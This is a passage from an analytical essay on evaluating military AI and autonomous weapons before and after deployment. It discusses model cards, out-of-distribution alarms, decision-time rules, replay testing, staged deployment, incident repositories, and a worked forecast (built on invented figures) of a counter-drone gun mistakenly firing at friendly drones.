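Americans for Responsible Innovation wants manufacturers to pass certification before they receive a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" listing its training data, known gaps, tested conditions, observed failures and unsuitable uses. Maven's users could have learned from such a card that the training images included no Ukrainian landscapes.

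A card can list only the gaps that somebody has noticed, and it describes one version of the software. The manufacturer would also write it before ordinary crews had used the system. It would therefore help testers choose what to try but could not replace their tests. A provision of the fiscal 2026 act moves partly in this direction by setting up a team to develop a standard way to assess military AI models, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

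Software can also check whether a weapon is still operating in the conditions it was tested in. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images produce similar lists. A second program can use these lists to measure how far a new image is from the training images. If the distance is too great, the weapon holds fire or refers the decision to its operator.

The difficulty is setting the limit. Suppose the check catches 80 per cent of unfamiliar objects but also flags 5 per cent of familiar ones, and that 100 of 10,000 objects are unfamiliar:

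correct warnings: 100 × 0.80 = 80

false warnings: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Only 14 per cent of the warnings are correct, so operators may learn to ignore them. The check also misses 20 unfamiliar objects. If the weapon holds fire after every warning, some false warnings will stop it from firing at real attackers.

Simpler checks, which don't require software to judge whether an image looks strange, would have helped in several past cases. Software can compare how long a system has been running with the length of its longest test, which would have produced a warning at Dhahran. It can compare an airliner's displayed position with its known route, which could have exposed the misaligned radar before the shootdown of Flight PS752. It can also tell the crew when IFF replies stop matching tracks, as happened aboard the Gettysburg.

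A 2026 U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, would require fail-safes that allow manual control when an enemy jams or deceives an autonomous system. Manual control suits a gun with its crew beside it better than a distant drone, because the jamming may also cut the operator's link to the drone. Testers would need to test the fail-safe itself, since changing modes can remove other protections, as it did for the gun at Lohatlha.

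**A minimum time to decide.** Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It says people need about three seconds to begin to understand a situation and gain little more after seven. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, so the figures may not hold for a crew facing a dozen tracks.

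More time alone would not have prevented the best-known accidents. The crew that shot down the Tornado may have had a minute, and the operator who shot down Flight PS752 had at least 20 seconds. The proposal would also exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay, which could include the kind of weapon whose accidents the paper cites as evidence. The proposal makes more sense for attack drones, which can often circle for another five seconds with little disadvantage.

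After each update, engineers can replay recordings of thousands of past encounters through the new version. They should compare its results with the previous version's case by case, because the overall score can hide new mistakes. They also need fresh recordings that the manufacturer has never seen, or the software will gradually become good at passing one particular test.

Testers can run replays every night, but replays leave out the crew and the rest of the network. They can also fail to reveal faults in the update process, like the one that made two Patriot interceptors miss in 2020. A sensible compromise would be to replay recordings for every version and hold live exercises at fixed intervals and whenever the replay results for friendly aircraft change.

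**Staged deployment.** An army can first run a new system with its weapon disconnected and record what it would have engaged. It can then require an operator's order for every shot, and only later allow automatic mode in limited areas. If 30,000 friendly flights pass without a mistaken engagement in the first stage, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for similar flights.

This is probably the best way to record many friendly flights, though in peacetime few of them would involve dangerous conditions and no enemy would be trying to deceive the system. Commanders under attack may also skip stages. There is pressure to move faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the slow approval of counter-drone weapons.

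**Incident reporting.** In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would create a repository of autonomous weapons' failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The law would also require the weapons to record how they select targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Automatic records matter because crews do not always report problems. The Gettysburg's crew, for example, had not properly reported its IFF faults. The repository would also need to count the friendly aircraft that each system tracked safely. The draft would task DOT&E with checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

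The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated 8 December 2026, includes a section on a test and evaluation repository. That repository, together with incident records, could supply data for the comparison of warnings and failures described earlier.

### A worked forecast

Suppose an army plans to protect an air base with a new counter-drone gun and wants to forecast how many times it will fire at a friendly drone in the first six months. The gun uses a camera and a neural network to label each object, and the crew must order every shot. The army expects 20,000 friendly drone flights near the base in that period.

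All the numbers below are invented. In the first four rows, every wrong label is assumed to lead to a shot, and each row updates the one above.

| Evidence | Calculation | Expected shots at friendly drones |
|---|---|---|
| Network labels 99.5 per cent of all test images correctly | 0.5 per cent of 20,000 | 100 |
| It labels 1 per cent of friendly drone images as hostile | 1 per cent of 20,000 | 200 |
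| In an exercise, it mislabels 4 of 100 friendly drones seen against hills and none of 300 seen against the sky | 4 per cent of the 2,000 flights expected against hills | 80 |
| After retraining, it makes no mistakes on 100 more passes against hills | 1 to 2.5 per cent of 2,000 | 20 to 50 |
| A test crew rejects 18 of 20 wrong labels that testers inserted | 10 per cent get through | 2 to 5 |
| Ordinary crews are probably less skilled | Assume 30 per cent get through | 6 to 15 |
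| An ally will fly 1,000 of the expected flights with a drone that the network has never seen | Assume it mislabels 20 per cent of them, and 30 per cent of those get through | 66 to 75 |

The manufacturer's overall accuracy is the weakest evidence because it mixes harmless mistakes with dangerous ones. The exercise improves the forecast by linking the mistakes to hills. But 300 passes against the sky without a mistake are still compatible with an error rate of up to 1 per cent, which could mean as many as 180 wrong labels among the 18,000 flights expected there.

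The range after retraining depends on how far the army trusts the repair. The lower figure comes from treating the retrained network as a new product, and the higher one from counting the earlier mistakes in full, using the Bayesian method described above. Retraining may also have created new mistakes on objects seen against the sky, so testers should replay the 300 recordings.

We raise the forecast for ordinary crews because of Patriot's repeated training problems. Good evidence supports raising it, but the size of the increase is a guess.

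The ally's drone adds 60 expected shots, most of the final figure, but no test supports that number. It would be 6 if the network mislabelled 2 per cent of these drones, and 240 if it mislabelled 80 per cent. The table also doesn't account for an enemy who copies the look of a friendly drone, or for a heavy attack that makes the crew switch to automatic mode. A forecaster could instead start from how often similar guns have hit friendly drones and adjust that rate with likelihood ratios, but no public count of such incidents seems to exist.

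Even so, the forecast is useful because it shows which test would be most valuable next. The army could fly the ally's drone past the unloaded gun 150 times. If the network made no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 2 per cent, and the expected number of shots at these drones would fall from 60 to 6 or fewer. If there is no time for this test, commanders can give the ally's drones a corridor in which the gun may not fire.
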